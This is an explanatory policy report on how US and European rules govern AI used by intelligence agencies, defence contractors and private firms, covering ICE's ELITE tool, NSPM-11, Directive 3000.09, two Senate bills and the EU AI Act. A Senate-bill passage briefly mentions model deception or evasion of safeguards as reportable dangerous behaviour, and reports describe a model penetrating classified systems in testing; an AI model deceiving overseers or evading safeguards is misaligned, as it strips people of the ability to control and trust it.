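# Oversight of government AI used through intelligence agencies, defence contractors and private firms

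## Three routes by which governments use AI outside the armed forces

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT series. Much of what a state does to watch, find and list people happens outside the armed forces, although arguments about how governments use these models often focus on the military and weapons. Intelligence agencies collect information about foreign powers and suspected threats, police and immigration agencies look for particular people, and both pay private firms to do part of the work. Many of the rules on military AI bind only a defence ministry, so whether they apply depends on who is running the model.

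In the United States, the boundary between the armed forces and the rest of government is unclear. The intelligence community, made up of the agencies and offices that the National Security Act lists as intelligence bodies, has 18 members. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for Congress, places nine of them inside the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War). The nine include the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks codes, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces intelligence from satellite images and maps. A general leads the NSA, but its main work is intelligence rather than combat. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence belong to no department, and the other seven members are spread over five civilian departments.

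An agency of this kind can use an AI model in three ways. It can run the model itself, pay a contractor to run it on the agency's behalf, or buy a finished result from a firm that ran a model on its own account. Such a result might be a list of addresses or a set of marked-up satellite images.

### The agency runs the model

Intelligence agencies seldom describe their own use of AI, but Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, did so in a speech on 9 April 2026. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), he said that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He described planned "coworkers" inside the agency's software that would help draft key judgments, check drafts against the agency's analytic standards and flag trends for a human analyst. Within a decade, he said, officers would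 manage teams of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) makes a claim that Defense One does not, that no human was involved in writing the report. Neither outlet gives the report's subject or says who read it before release, so it is unclear how much this difference matters.

Statements by suppliers (the firms that develop or provide the models) also indicate that national security agencies use AI. In June 2025 Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* announced a custom set of models that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using in classified settings. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), listed intelligence analysis, operational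 planning and cyber operations among the uses of Claude across the defence department and other national security agencies. These statements are good evidence that the agencies have the models, but weaker evidence of how they use them.

The NSA's use of AI is harder to document. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, relaying a Financial Times report of June 2026, describes the agency using Mythos, an Anthropic model with a strong record of finding software flaws, to attack foreign networks. About half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working at the agency to adapt the model, but it was unclear whether they took part in live operations. On 23 June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the agency had lost access to the newest version. The NSA therefore evidently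 had access to Mythos, but the account of offensive use still rests on press reports.

Agencies also build their own tools. The CIA made Osiris, a generative AI platform that summarises large amounts of openly available material, and all 18 members of the intelligence community use it, according to the trade outlet ExecutiveBiz. The Defense Intelligence Agency has put a language model called ChatDIA on a top-secret government network. On 5 June 2026, President Trump issued NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security that ordered agencies to adopt frontier models faster and build closer relationships with the firms that make them (Government Executive, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026). The CIA has since opened an Office of Corporate Partnerships as a single point of contact for industry, and the NSA plans an AI centre, according to *How Intelligence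 Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026).

### A contractor runs it for the agency

A contractor is a private firm that operates a system or performs a task for a government agency under contract. One example comes from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a part of the Department of Homeland Security that is not a member of the intelligence community. The department's *AI Use Case Inventory* for 2025 lists a generative AI tool, already in use, that extracts addresses from messy records such as warrants and rap sheets so that officers can build leads. FedScoop reported in January 2026 that the tool is called ELITE and uses technology from Palantir, a data-analysis company.

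The department's description makes ELITE sound like a clerical aid. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, based on internal ICE material and an official's testimony, reports that the tool fills a map with potential deportation targets, opens a dossier on each person and attaches a "confidence score" to the person's current address. ICE officers use it to find places where many people they might detain could be living. The two accounts are compatible, since a tool that extracts addresses can also supply them to a map. But the choice of description matters because federal policy requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), the White House budget office defines this as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The department first presumed ELITE to be high-impact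 and then determined that it was not.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of ELITE's daily operation Palantir handles and how much ICE does. OpenAI has been more explicit about its own part in a government system. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February, describes a cloud-only deployment with safety controls that OpenAI runs. These include classifiers, programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, which OpenAI can update while the customer is using the system. OpenAI is therefore both the supplier and, in part, the operator. The contract illustrates this arrangement but is not an example of intelligence use, because the customer is the defence department and OpenAI added in an update of 2 March that defence intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement.

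The presence of Anthropic engineers at the NSA suggests that the difference between an agency running a model itself and having a firm run it is a matter of degree. An agency may own the computers and give the orders but rely on the firm's staff to make the model work.

### A firm runs it and sells the result

The clearest official examples are Luno A and Luno B, two purchasing programmes of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). In September 2024 the agency chose ten firms to supply computer vision (software that recognises objects in images) and analysis under Luno A, a contract worth up to $290 million, according to its *NGA awards $290 million Luno A commercial data contract* (2024). In January 2025 it chose 13 firms for Luno B, which has a ceiling of $200 million, according to its *NGA announces selectees for $200M Luno B IDIQ* (2025). Less of the process passes through government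 hands than in ordinary contracting. Under Luno A the firms obtain the source images and data on the commercial market, according to SatNews' *BlueHalo selected by NGA for assessments of commercially acquired GEOINT data* (2024). One of the ten, Maxar, runs its own computer-vision models on its own archive of satellite pictures and delivers "automated object detections" and analysis, according to Ex Terra's *NGA Awards IDIQ Contract to Maxar*. Such image recognition is older and narrower than a frontier model, but the arrangement does not depend on which kind of model the firm uses.

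ICE buys information about people from contractors that do "skip tracing", the trade name for finding someone whose whereabouts are unknown. ICE sends each contractor as many as 50,000 names a month, and the firms mine databases and use AI to help locate those people, according to an American Immigration Council analysis that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) summarised in April. 404 Media's *ICE Contracts Company Making Bounty Hunter AI Agents* found that ICE had paid hundreds of thousands of dollars to a company that says its AI agents also map a target's family and associates. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE plans cash rewards for private bounty hunters* records a report of 27 August 2026 that ICE had placed $57.1 million in new orders with 14 firms, each order roughly triple the first ones of December 2025. Under the contracts, firms earn bonuses based on the number of people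 they find.

Some of these sellers are far outside the established defence industry. Scripps News found that one of them, A.I. Solutions 87, lists a single-family home in Wisconsin as its address and could earn more than $48 million. ICE did not answer the outlet's questions about how it chose the winners.

### Who normally checks

In an armed force, the president and the defence secretary give orders to senior commanders, who give orders to those below them. A superior can halt an operation under way and discipline the people who carried it out, and must answer to his own superior for what they did. Intelligence agencies also have directors and ranks, but they do most of their work in secret, so the public and most legislators cannot judge it by its visible results, and Congress has added checks by overseers outside an agency's chain of command.

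The main overseers in Congress are the Senate and House intelligence committees, which were set up in 1976 and 1977 after investigations into, among other things, the CIA's surveillance of Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. Agencies must keep the two committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, including significant planned ones, and must report illegal activities and serious failures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (2018). The committees also authorise programmes, which gives them some control over funding. Other committees, including those for the armed services, judiciary and homeland security, also have oversight roles. Some observers think this dilutes the intelligence committees' authority, while others welcome the additional scrutiny. The Senate Intelligence Committee generally handles nominees to lead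 intelligence bodies outside the defence department, and the Senate Armed Services Committee handles those inside it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence Community (IC)* (2026), though a nominee for NSA director may go before both.

These channels do carry information about AI. On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a banking committee hearing that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours during testing, citing the head of the NSA. The NSA declined to comment, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The public learned of the tests because Warner chose to mention them.

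Inspectors general work closer to the agencies they oversee. A statutory inspector general holds an office created by Congress and is meant to be an independent, nonpartisan investigator of waste, fraud and abuse (Congressional Research Service, *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government*, 2026). A 1989 law gave the CIA one, and another covers the intelligence community as a whole. The intelligence community's inspector general sends a report every six months, first to the Director of National Intelligence, who has 30 days to pass it to the intelligence committees and may add comments (Intelligence Community Inspector General, *Semiannual Report*, 2026). The current inspector general, Fox, told the House Intelligence Committee in June that the question was whether inspectors general and the committees "can learn the truth in time to act" (*Statement for the Record*, 2026).

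Agency lawyers act earliest, reviewing a proposed operation or purchase before it begins, and can object that the law forbids it. Because they work for the agency, they are an internal check rather than overseers in the sense used here. Courts usually act last. A special court rules in secret on government requests for some kinds of surveillance, but otherwise a judge can act only when somebody sues. People can sue only if they know that something happened, and a person whom an agency is secretly watching does not know. Anthropic could go to court in March 2026, during its dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the use of Claude, because the measures against it were public, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) recounts.

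Armed forces also have lawyers, inspectors general and committees, so the contrast is easy to overstate. But a commander can order a unit to stop using a model, while an overseer must first find out about the model and then rely mostly on questions, reports and budgets.

Officials often classify these activities by titles of the US Code, the collected federal statutes. They use "Title 10" for military operations under the defence secretary's command and "Title 50" for intelligence activities, above all the CIA's. Many defence bodies, including the NSA, work under both. The defence secretary also holds powers under both titles, and Wall (2011), in *Demystifying the Title 10-Title 50 Debate*, argues that these powers support one another and are not alternatives. The shorthand can therefore mislead. Chesney (2012), in *Military-Intelligence Convergence and the Law of the Title 10/Title 50 Debate*,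 recalls that Leon Panetta, then director of the CIA, called the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden a "title 50" operation, although Navy SEALs carried it out.

### Four ways accountability can fail

An accountability gap can open at four different points, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

- A coverage gap exists where no rule applies to what was done: once the Department of Homeland Security had determined that ELITE was not high-impact, the safeguards that federal policy reserves for high-impact AI did not bind it.
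- An information gap exists where a rule applies but no overseer can see whether anyone is following it, as when an inspector general asks why a name is on a purchased list and the seller will not open its model to inspection.
- In a responsibility gap the facts are known and still nobody can be identified as answerable, for instance because the officer trusted the software, the contractor followed the officer's instructions and the supplier never learned of the case.
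- A remedy gap leaves the injured person without redress, like a traveller whom border officers stop again and again because of a secret score that she has no means of contesting.

### One model, four users

Suppose a government has access to a frontier model that can search a large combined pool of intercepted messages, border records, social media posts, and location histories bought from data brokers. An official describes the kind of person to look for, and the model returns a ranked list of names, with a score and a short reason for each. People then use the top of the list to decide whom to put under closer surveillance or, in an armed conflict, whom to target.

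The example is invented, but its parts exist. Amodei points out in his statement that the US government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that powerful AI can assemble this scattered data into a picture of any person's life, automatically and on a massive scale. ELITE scores addresses, which is more modest than ranking people but fairly close to it.

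Now keep the model and the task the same and change who runs it:

- (a) An armed force runs the model and passes the names to its commanders.
- (b) An intelligence agency runs it, and the agency's own officers act on the list.
- (c) A contractor's staff run it for the agency, using the agency's data.
- (d) A firm runs it on its own account and sells the agency only the ranking. This firm has no intercepted messages, so it works from what it can buy or collect.

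Suppose also that the list contains a mistake. A man ranks near the top because his phone has spent hundreds of nights within a few metres of a suspect's phone. The two men are neighbours who share a wall and have never spoken. The error comes from the purchased location data, which all four users have, so it appears in all four lists. The man doesn't know that any of the lists exist.

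## Rules that follow the institution and rules that follow the activity

All four users in the example give the same man the same undeserved rank, but some rules would bind the armed force and not the other three. Other rules would apply to the ranking no matter who produced it, and a few of those matter mainly because they exempt it from a stricter set of rules.

An institution-based rule applies because of who acts, while a function-based rule applies because of the activity, whichever body carries it out. Most legal texts mention both a body and an activity, so the wording alone can be misleading. A simple test is to imagine a different body carrying out the same activity and check whether the rule still applies. If it doesn't, the rule is institution-based, even if it contains detailed conditions about the activity.

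Swapping the Army for the NSA can't show whether a Defense Department rule follows the institution or the activity, because the NSA is part of that department. The swaps here therefore go from an armed force to the CIA, then to a contractor working for the CIA, and finally to a firm that sells the CIA a finished result.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The best-known American rule on military AI is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The latest public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, and "semi-autonomous" ones that attack only targets a person has chosen. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate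 levels of human judgment over the use of ...". Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three before the department fields them. Some defensive systems are exempt from this review, such as operator-supervised weapons that protect a base or ship from sudden attack.

The directive applies only to the secretary's office, the military departments, the combatant commands, the defence agencies and "all other organizational entities within the DoD". If the Air Force wants to field an armed drone that picks its own target, the senior officials must review it, but if the CIA wants to field the same drone, the directive requires nothing. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic pointed out this gap after the 2023 revision, in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, and noted that the CIA had played an active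 part in drone operations abroad. The United States then had no government-wide policy on such weapons, and none for their use by police or border agencies.

The directive affects contractors only indirectly. It covers the design and purchase of weapons for the department, so a firm that builds one for the Air Force must deliver something that can pass the review. The same firm faces no such requirement when it builds a weapon for the CIA.

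Even inside the department, the directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", unarmed platforms, and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. The NSA must follow the directive, but using Mythos to attack foreign networks, as press reports describe, would fall under the first exclusion. A model that only ranks people for a commander is probably not a weapon system, so the directive may not apply even to the armed force in the running example. An institution-based rule can therefore miss an activity either because a body outside the institution performs it or because the rule does not cover that kind of activity.

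The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still described the update as yet to come, and there was no public sign of a revised text as of 7 October 2026. The department may have finished one without publishing it. It cleared the 2023 version for public release, but it does not always publish such documents. In April it revised its doctrine on choosing targets without announcing the change, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That doctrine foresees systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. The only public edition dates from 2018.

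Some members of Congress have tried to find out more. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has revealed little about how it has applied the directive to particular weapons. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, congressional Democrats fear that the administration wants to weaken safety protocols and human input. Whatever the new version contains, it will not close the gap the Harvard clinic described, because a defence secretary cannot issue orders to the CIA.

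### Two Senate bills

Two U.S. Senate bills introduced in June 2026 would put limits on military AI into statute. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S.4656) on 2 June, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act, S.4697) on 8 June. Both bills went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, and neither names the CIA.

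S.4656 would bar the Department of Defense from using AI to give a citizen or permanent resident in the United States a threat score, map that person's associations or keep a watchlist entry on them, with exceptions including specific threats to the department's people or sites. The bill would also create a category of "high-consequence" uses, including support for lethal targeting and cyber operations with effects outside the department's own networks. Before the first such use in operations, an official of at least under-secretary rank would have to confirm in writing that the department had tested the system, reviewed its legality and set up logs. The cyber provision would cover part of what Directive 3000.09 leaves out.

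If the neighbour in the example is an American living in Ohio, the bill would generally stop the Army from scoring him with AI, but it would not stop the CIA, the FBI or ICE from doing so. The bill would affect suppliers only through a contract clause requiring any firm that provides a frontier model to the department to report certain incidents. The firm would have 72 hours to report stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and seven days to report newly discovered dangerous behaviour, such as deception or evasion of safeguards. The limits on scoring and watchlists do not bind the firm.

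The bill is harder to apply when the department buys a list. It forbids the department to "use" AI to collect or analyse information about Americans for these purposes. Suppose a firm runs its own model and the Army buys a spreadsheet of names from it. An Army lawyer could argue that only the firm has used AI, because the Army has used only a spreadsheet. An opponent could answer that paying someone to do the analysis counts as using AI, and the bill does not settle the question.

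The HALO Act goes further on both counts. It covers AI that the department uses, that others use on its behalf and that others share with it, so it also applies to contractors. If the department passes a system, its data or an analytical product to another federal agency, the prohibitions still apply. The CIA would therefore have to follow them when it used a target list from the NSA, but not when it made its own list. The department also could not buy personal data that a third party had obtained in a way the bill forbids the department to use. Because "personal data" includes derived data about an identifiable person, this ban would probably cover the purchased ranking.

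But the exceptions may undo much of this. Section 10 exempts cyberspace capabilities from the prohibitions, in nearly the same words as Directive 3000.09. It also exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". Most software for analysing people is not a weapon system. If such software counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous, the exception removes most of section 7's surveillance limits, even though section 7 expressly covers intelligence analysis. Schiff is very unlikely to have intended that, and a court might read the exception narrowly. The drafters probably copied a list of exclusions from a directive about weapons into a bill that also covers surveillance.

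Both bills are institution-based under the test. Replacing the department with the CIA removes every limit in S.4656. In the HALO Act, the limits still apply after that change only where the department had a role in the system or the data.

### Definitions that follow the use

American law already defines national security systems largely by function, in a definition written for computer security. Under section 3552 of title 44 of the US Code, an information system qualifies if its function, operation or use involves intelligence activities, cryptologic work related to national security, command of military forces, or equipment that forms part of a weapon. A system that is critical to a military or intelligence mission also qualifies, unless it serves routine business such as payroll. Whatever its function, a system also qualifies if the agency always protects it under the procedures for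 classified information.

The definition of a national security system covers systems that an agency runs and systems that a contractor or other organisation runs on the agency's behalf. An intelligence database therefore remains a national security system if it moves from the NSA to the CIA, to a unit of the Department of Homeland Security or to a contractor's data centre. But a firm that builds a ranking on its own account and then offers it for sale is not obviously acting on an agency's behalf, so its computers may fall outside the definition even though the list they produce goes straight into intelligence work.

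NSPM-11 builds on this definition. It addresses the "national security enterprise", which consists of the Department of War, the intelligence community, and other agencies that use national security systems "or otherwise serve a national security role". The first two are named, but other agencies qualify by what they do, and the memorandum does not define a national security role. Whether ICE belongs to the enterprise when it looks for people to deport therefore depends on whether someone in the executive branch considers deportation a matter of national security.

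In Europe, the function-based wording appears mostly in exemptions. The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. Article 2(3) exempts systems sold, deployed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". A private analytics firm working only for a national intelligence service therefore gets the same exemption as the service.

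The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with a wider membership than the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. Article 3 requires each state to apply the convention to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, and to address the risks from other private actors in a suitable way. It also lets a state exempt activities related to the protection of its national security interests, provided that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence.

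The table applies the test to these texts. In the two European rows, a European state's intelligence service takes the place of the CIA.

| Text | Armed force | CIA | Contractor for the CIA | Firm selling the CIA a result | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Applies to weapons | No | No | No | Institution-based duty |
| S.4656 (bill) | Applies | No | No | No | Institution-based duty |
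| HALO Act (bill) | Applies | Only to what the department shares | Only to what the department shares | No | Institution-based duty that follows shared products |
| National security system, 44 U.S.C. 3552 | Applies | Applies | Applies | Probably not | Function-based definition |
| NSPM-11 | Applies | Applies | Through the CIA's duties | Only to the CIA's use of the result | Mixed duty |
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt if the purpose is exclusively national security | Function-based exemption |
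| Council of Europe convention, Article 3 | Outside | State may exempt | State may exempt | State may exempt | Function-based exemption |

The American duties apply least to firms that use AI and sell only the finished result. Banning an agency from using AI in certain ways does little to restrict it if it buys only that result.

### What NSPM-11 requires

NSPM-11 covers more of the US government than any other text in the table. Accountability is one of four "pillars" in its statement of policy. Under that pillar, agencies may not develop or use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or "conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Commanders, directors and agency heads remain responsible for compliance.

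The ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to the law, because such surveillance was already illegal. Most of the disputed practices are ones the government considers lawful, such as the purchase and analysis of personal data that Amodei described, and the pillar does not change their status. It does place responsibility on identifiable people, which matters if an officer later blames the software. A summary by Small Wars Journal (2026) describes commanders at every level as "personally accountable", but the memorandum does not contain the word "personally" or attach any penalty.

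How agencies govern AI in national security systems also depends on a policy that was still to be written. The budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for those systems, had 90 days to issue it, with requirements for implementation and reporting. The policy should be as consistent as possible with the rules for civilian systems, "to the extent appropriate". The heads of intelligence agencies had a right to be consulted and could dispute what counts as appropriate. A strict version would bring testing and human oversight into intelligence work, while a loose one could treat most civilian safeguards as inappropriate there.

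NSPM-11 also promised a classified annex within the same 90 days, "to address sensitive national security issues". The public text does not indicate whether the annex adds restrictions or grants exceptions, so outsiders cannot learn the whole rule from it. An agency must tell two White House advisers within 30 days if it exempts a company from the order to end contracts with firms that repeatedly violate the policy. A joint strategy on AI risk and a set of testing methods also go to White House officials for review. No provision sends anything to Congress or to an inspector general, although the older duty to keep the intelligence committees informed remains in force.

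Under its final section, the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States. Presidents of both parties put this clause in most of their directives, so it is not a sign of special hostility to oversight. The neighbour therefore could not sue for a breach of the accountability pillar and would have to base any claim on another law.

### The memorandum it replaced

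NSPM-11 rescinded both National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden signed in October 2024, and its "associated guidance". The most important guidance was a framework for AI in national security systems. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, notes that NSM-25 applied mainly to the government and not to the private sector. Within government, the framework applied by function, covering AI used as a component of a national security system in any agency.

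The framework barred agencies from certain uses of AI, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or removing the human from decisions about using nuclear weapons. For another list of high-impact uses, agencies had to test the system, assess its risks, train its operators and keep an annual inventory of the uses. Officials could waive some of these duties, and the framework gave injured people no more right to sue than its successor does. But it gave inspectors general, journalists and agency lawyers a public list to compare an agency's practices against. The HALO Act would restore several of the framework's prohibitions in similar words, but only for the Defense Department and those who receive its products.

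The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy while pushing agencies to deploy AI faster. The White House defends the change on grounds of need and the chain of command. According to NSPM-11, earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy", relied too much on single vendors and kept the best technology from the people who needed it, while rivals built AI weapons with little regard for human oversight. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to give soldiers and intelligence officers advanced, reliable systems while still ensuring responsible use.

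Giovanni Rocco of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns on AI policy, welcomed the White House memorandum on national security AI, including the updated policies and the plans to hire technical staff (Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*). *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by two experts writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, finds both merits and open questions, as its title indicates, and discusses what Congress should do next.

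EPIC has the stronger argument about what the public can check today. The memorandum removed a detailed framework immediately, with a replacement promised for later. The White House may be right that the old rules slowed useful work, but by ordering a new governance policy it concedes that some policy is necessary. Until that policy exists, the main limits on AI in intelligence systems are the Constitution, older surveillance laws and each agency's internal rules.

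The updated weapons directive, the governance policy and the classified annex were due by 3 September 2026, and the strategy on AI risk and the standard testing methods were due for White House review by 3 October. As of 7 October, there is no public sign of any of them. This is weak evidence of delay, because the annex is secret and the two documents due in October could stay under White House review for some time before publication. The absence of the governance policy is stronger evidence. Agencies across the government must carry it out, and it should resemble a published civilian memorandum, so it would be difficult to put into effect without leaving some public trace.

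### An exemption can follow the activity too

A function-based rule is often the obvious way to close the gap in Directive 3000.09, because nobody can avoid a rule that covers the activity by handing the work to the CIA or a contractor. But as the texts above show, a function-based definition can widen an exemption as easily as it can widen a duty.

The American example is M-25-21, the budget office memorandum of April 2025 that contains the civilian rules on AI. For high-impact AI, it requires agencies to test the system before use, assess its effects, monitor it, keep a trained human able to intervene, and give people a way to appeal. The memorandum does not cover AI that an agency uses as a component of a national security system, and it adopts the broad definition of such systems in title 44, which includes contractors. Because this exemption follows the activity, it applies to a contractor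 studying border records for a Homeland Security intelligence unit. That contractor would have remained under the civilian rules if the budget office had instead exempted "the CIA and the NSA" by name.

NSPM-11 might fix this by restoring the safeguards through the separate policy for national security systems, but that policy has no public text so far. For now, the civilian memorandum does not cover the contractor, and the framework that used to cover such work is gone.

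Systems with both civilian and intelligence uses are the hardest to classify. The FBI, for example, is both a police force and a member of the intelligence community. Suppose it has a model that searches phone and travel records. One agent uses it to look for a suspect in a bank fraud, and another uses it to trace the contacts of a suspected foreign spy. The tracing involves intelligence activities. Does the fraud search keep the civilian safeguards?

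M-25-21 exempts AI "when" it is part of a national security system, which suggests judging each use separately. On that reading, the fraud suspect keeps his protections. But title 44 applies the label to an information system rather than a single search, and a system qualifies if its use "involves" intelligence activities. On this second reading, the afternoon's work exempts the whole system, and the fraud suspect loses the safeguards even though nobody suspects him of spying. The second reading is closer to the statute's wording, and it gives an agency a reason to put police work and intelligence work on one platform.

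The EU's AI Act treats the same case differently because it exempts a system only if its purpose is *exclusively* military, defence or national security. A recital in its explanatory preamble confirms that a system sold for both national security and law enforcement falls within the Act. Police use of a shared platform therefore keeps its safeguards, although the intelligence service may continue its own use outside the Act. An "involves" test would exempt the mixed system from the ordinary rules. Both tests are based on function, so in a mixed case the wording of the test can matter more than whether the rule follows the institution or the function.

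The national security exemption in the EU's AI Act is still wider than it would be if it depended on who carries out the activity. In *Privacy International* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law applied when a state ordered telecoms companies to hand bulk communications data to its intelligence agencies. Although the purpose was national security, the processing came under EU law because private companies were doing it. Work that state agencies carried out directly, without imposing duties on the companies, could remain outside. The involvement of a private firm therefore narrowed the exemption from EU privacy law. Article 2(3) of the AI Act prevents the same argument by applying its exemption "regardless of the type of entity", so a firm running a model solely for an intelligence service cannot fall under the Act merely because it is a firm.

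Who applies the label also matters. In the United States, the agency that operates a system makes the initial decision on whether it is a national security system. The Department of Homeland Security similarly decided that ELITE was not high-impact. But ELITE remained under memorandum M-25-21, so that decision appeared in a public inventory, where journalists could find and dispute it. If the department had treated ELITE as part of a national security system, the memorandum would not have required an inventory entry.

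## Covert action, intelligence collection or military operation

Like the rules for ELITE, American law on secret operations abroad depends heavily on labels. An operation may be classed as covert action, intelligence collection or traditional military activity. The category determines whether the president must approve it in writing, which congressional committees are told, and whether they are told before or after it takes place.

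Suppose the neighbour in the example is a foreigner living in a country where the United States is hunting members of an armed group, and officials will use the ranked list to choose whom to kill. Neither the model nor the list determines whether this is covert action, intelligence collection or a military operation.

### What counts as covert action

The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* (section 3093 of title 50) defines covert action as government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, where the government intends to hide its role. Killing the leader of an armed group changes military conditions abroad, so a strike that does this meets the definition if the government also plans to hide its role. The definition is function-based and names no agency, so it covers the Army and civilian departments such as Agriculture as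 well as the CIA.

Watford, in *A New Framework for Cyber Operations*, traces the current definition of covert action to the Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974, which required presidential approval for everything the CIA did abroad except collecting intelligence. The amendment covered many trivial activities and did not apply to other agencies. A 1981 executive order extended the requirement to any agency engaged in covert action but did not define the term precisely. Congress adopted the current definition in 1991.

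Four exceptions narrow the statute's definition of covert action. Two cover ordinary police work abroad and routine support to other agencies' open activities. The two that matter here cover activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence, and traditional military activities or routine support to them. Running the model to rank people is intelligence work, so an agency does not need presidential approval under this statute to do it. Killing the man at the top of the list has to be classified separately.

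### The presidential finding

Before a covert action begins, the president must determine that it is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security. A document called a finding records this decision. In an emergency, the president may decide before the finding is written, but someone must record the decision at the time and turn that record into a written finding within 48 hours. Apart from that short delay, a finding cannot approve something that has already happened. Section 3094 bars agencies from spending money on a covert action until the finding exists.

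Each finding must list every department, agency or other government entity that is authorised to fund the action or take a significant part in it. It must also specify whether the president expects to use a third party, such as a foreign intelligence service or a militia. The statute does not generally treat government contractors as third parties, so a finding could list the CIA and disclose the use of a foreign partner but leave out the firm whose software chose the targets. Contractors working for an agency other than the CIA must still follow either the CIA's rules or written rules that their own agency has adopted for covert action.

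A finding cannot authorise a breach of the Constitution or of any statute. The clause that sets this limit does not mention international law. Another provision forbids covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media. That ban depends on intent, so it probably would not stop an AI-written propaganda campaign aimed at foreigners, even if some Americans would also read it.

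### Who hears about it, and when

The president must report a finding in writing to the two intelligence committees as soon as possible after approving it and before the action starts. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may limit the report to eight people: the chairman and senior minority member of each committee, the Speaker and minority leader of the House, and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate. The other committee members then learn that a finding exists and receive a general description of it. Within 180 days, the president must either give all committee members access to the finding or explain again why access is still limited.

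The president can also delay all notice, but must then inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and give reasons. The statute sets no number of days and does not give the committees a vote. They can demand documents, including the legal basis for the action, and Congress can refuse to fund the action.

Intelligence collection has looser rules. Agencies have a general duty to keep the committees informed, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023), an intelligence community directive lets each agency decide which activities are significant enough to report. The agency then generally has 14 days to report them. The directive's examples include new collection techniques that depart significantly from earlier practice. A model that ranks much of a country's population from phone records looks like such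 a technique, although an agency could reply that the model only analyses data it already had. For especially sensitive programmes, officials sometimes brief only the four committee leaders. No statute provides for this, but the committees have reportedly come to accept it.

### The military exception

The statute does not define "traditional military activities". The term's meaning comes from congressional committee reports from 1990 and 1991, which guide interpretation but are not law.

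The 1990 version would have required a finding whenever the military carried out an operation abroad that the government did not intend to acknowledge. The Pentagon objected that this would cover deception operations, some peacetime psychological operations and some preparations for future missions, and President George H. W. Bush vetoed the bill. Under the 1991 compromise, as Watford describes it, even an unacknowledged operation can be a traditional military activity if military personnel command and execute it and if hostilities are under way or anticipated. Hostilities count as anticipated if the president or defence secretary has approved planning for them. According to the conference report quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the American role in the *overall* operation must also be apparent or due for public acknowledgement, so the Pentagon can keep a single raid secret within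 a publicly known war.

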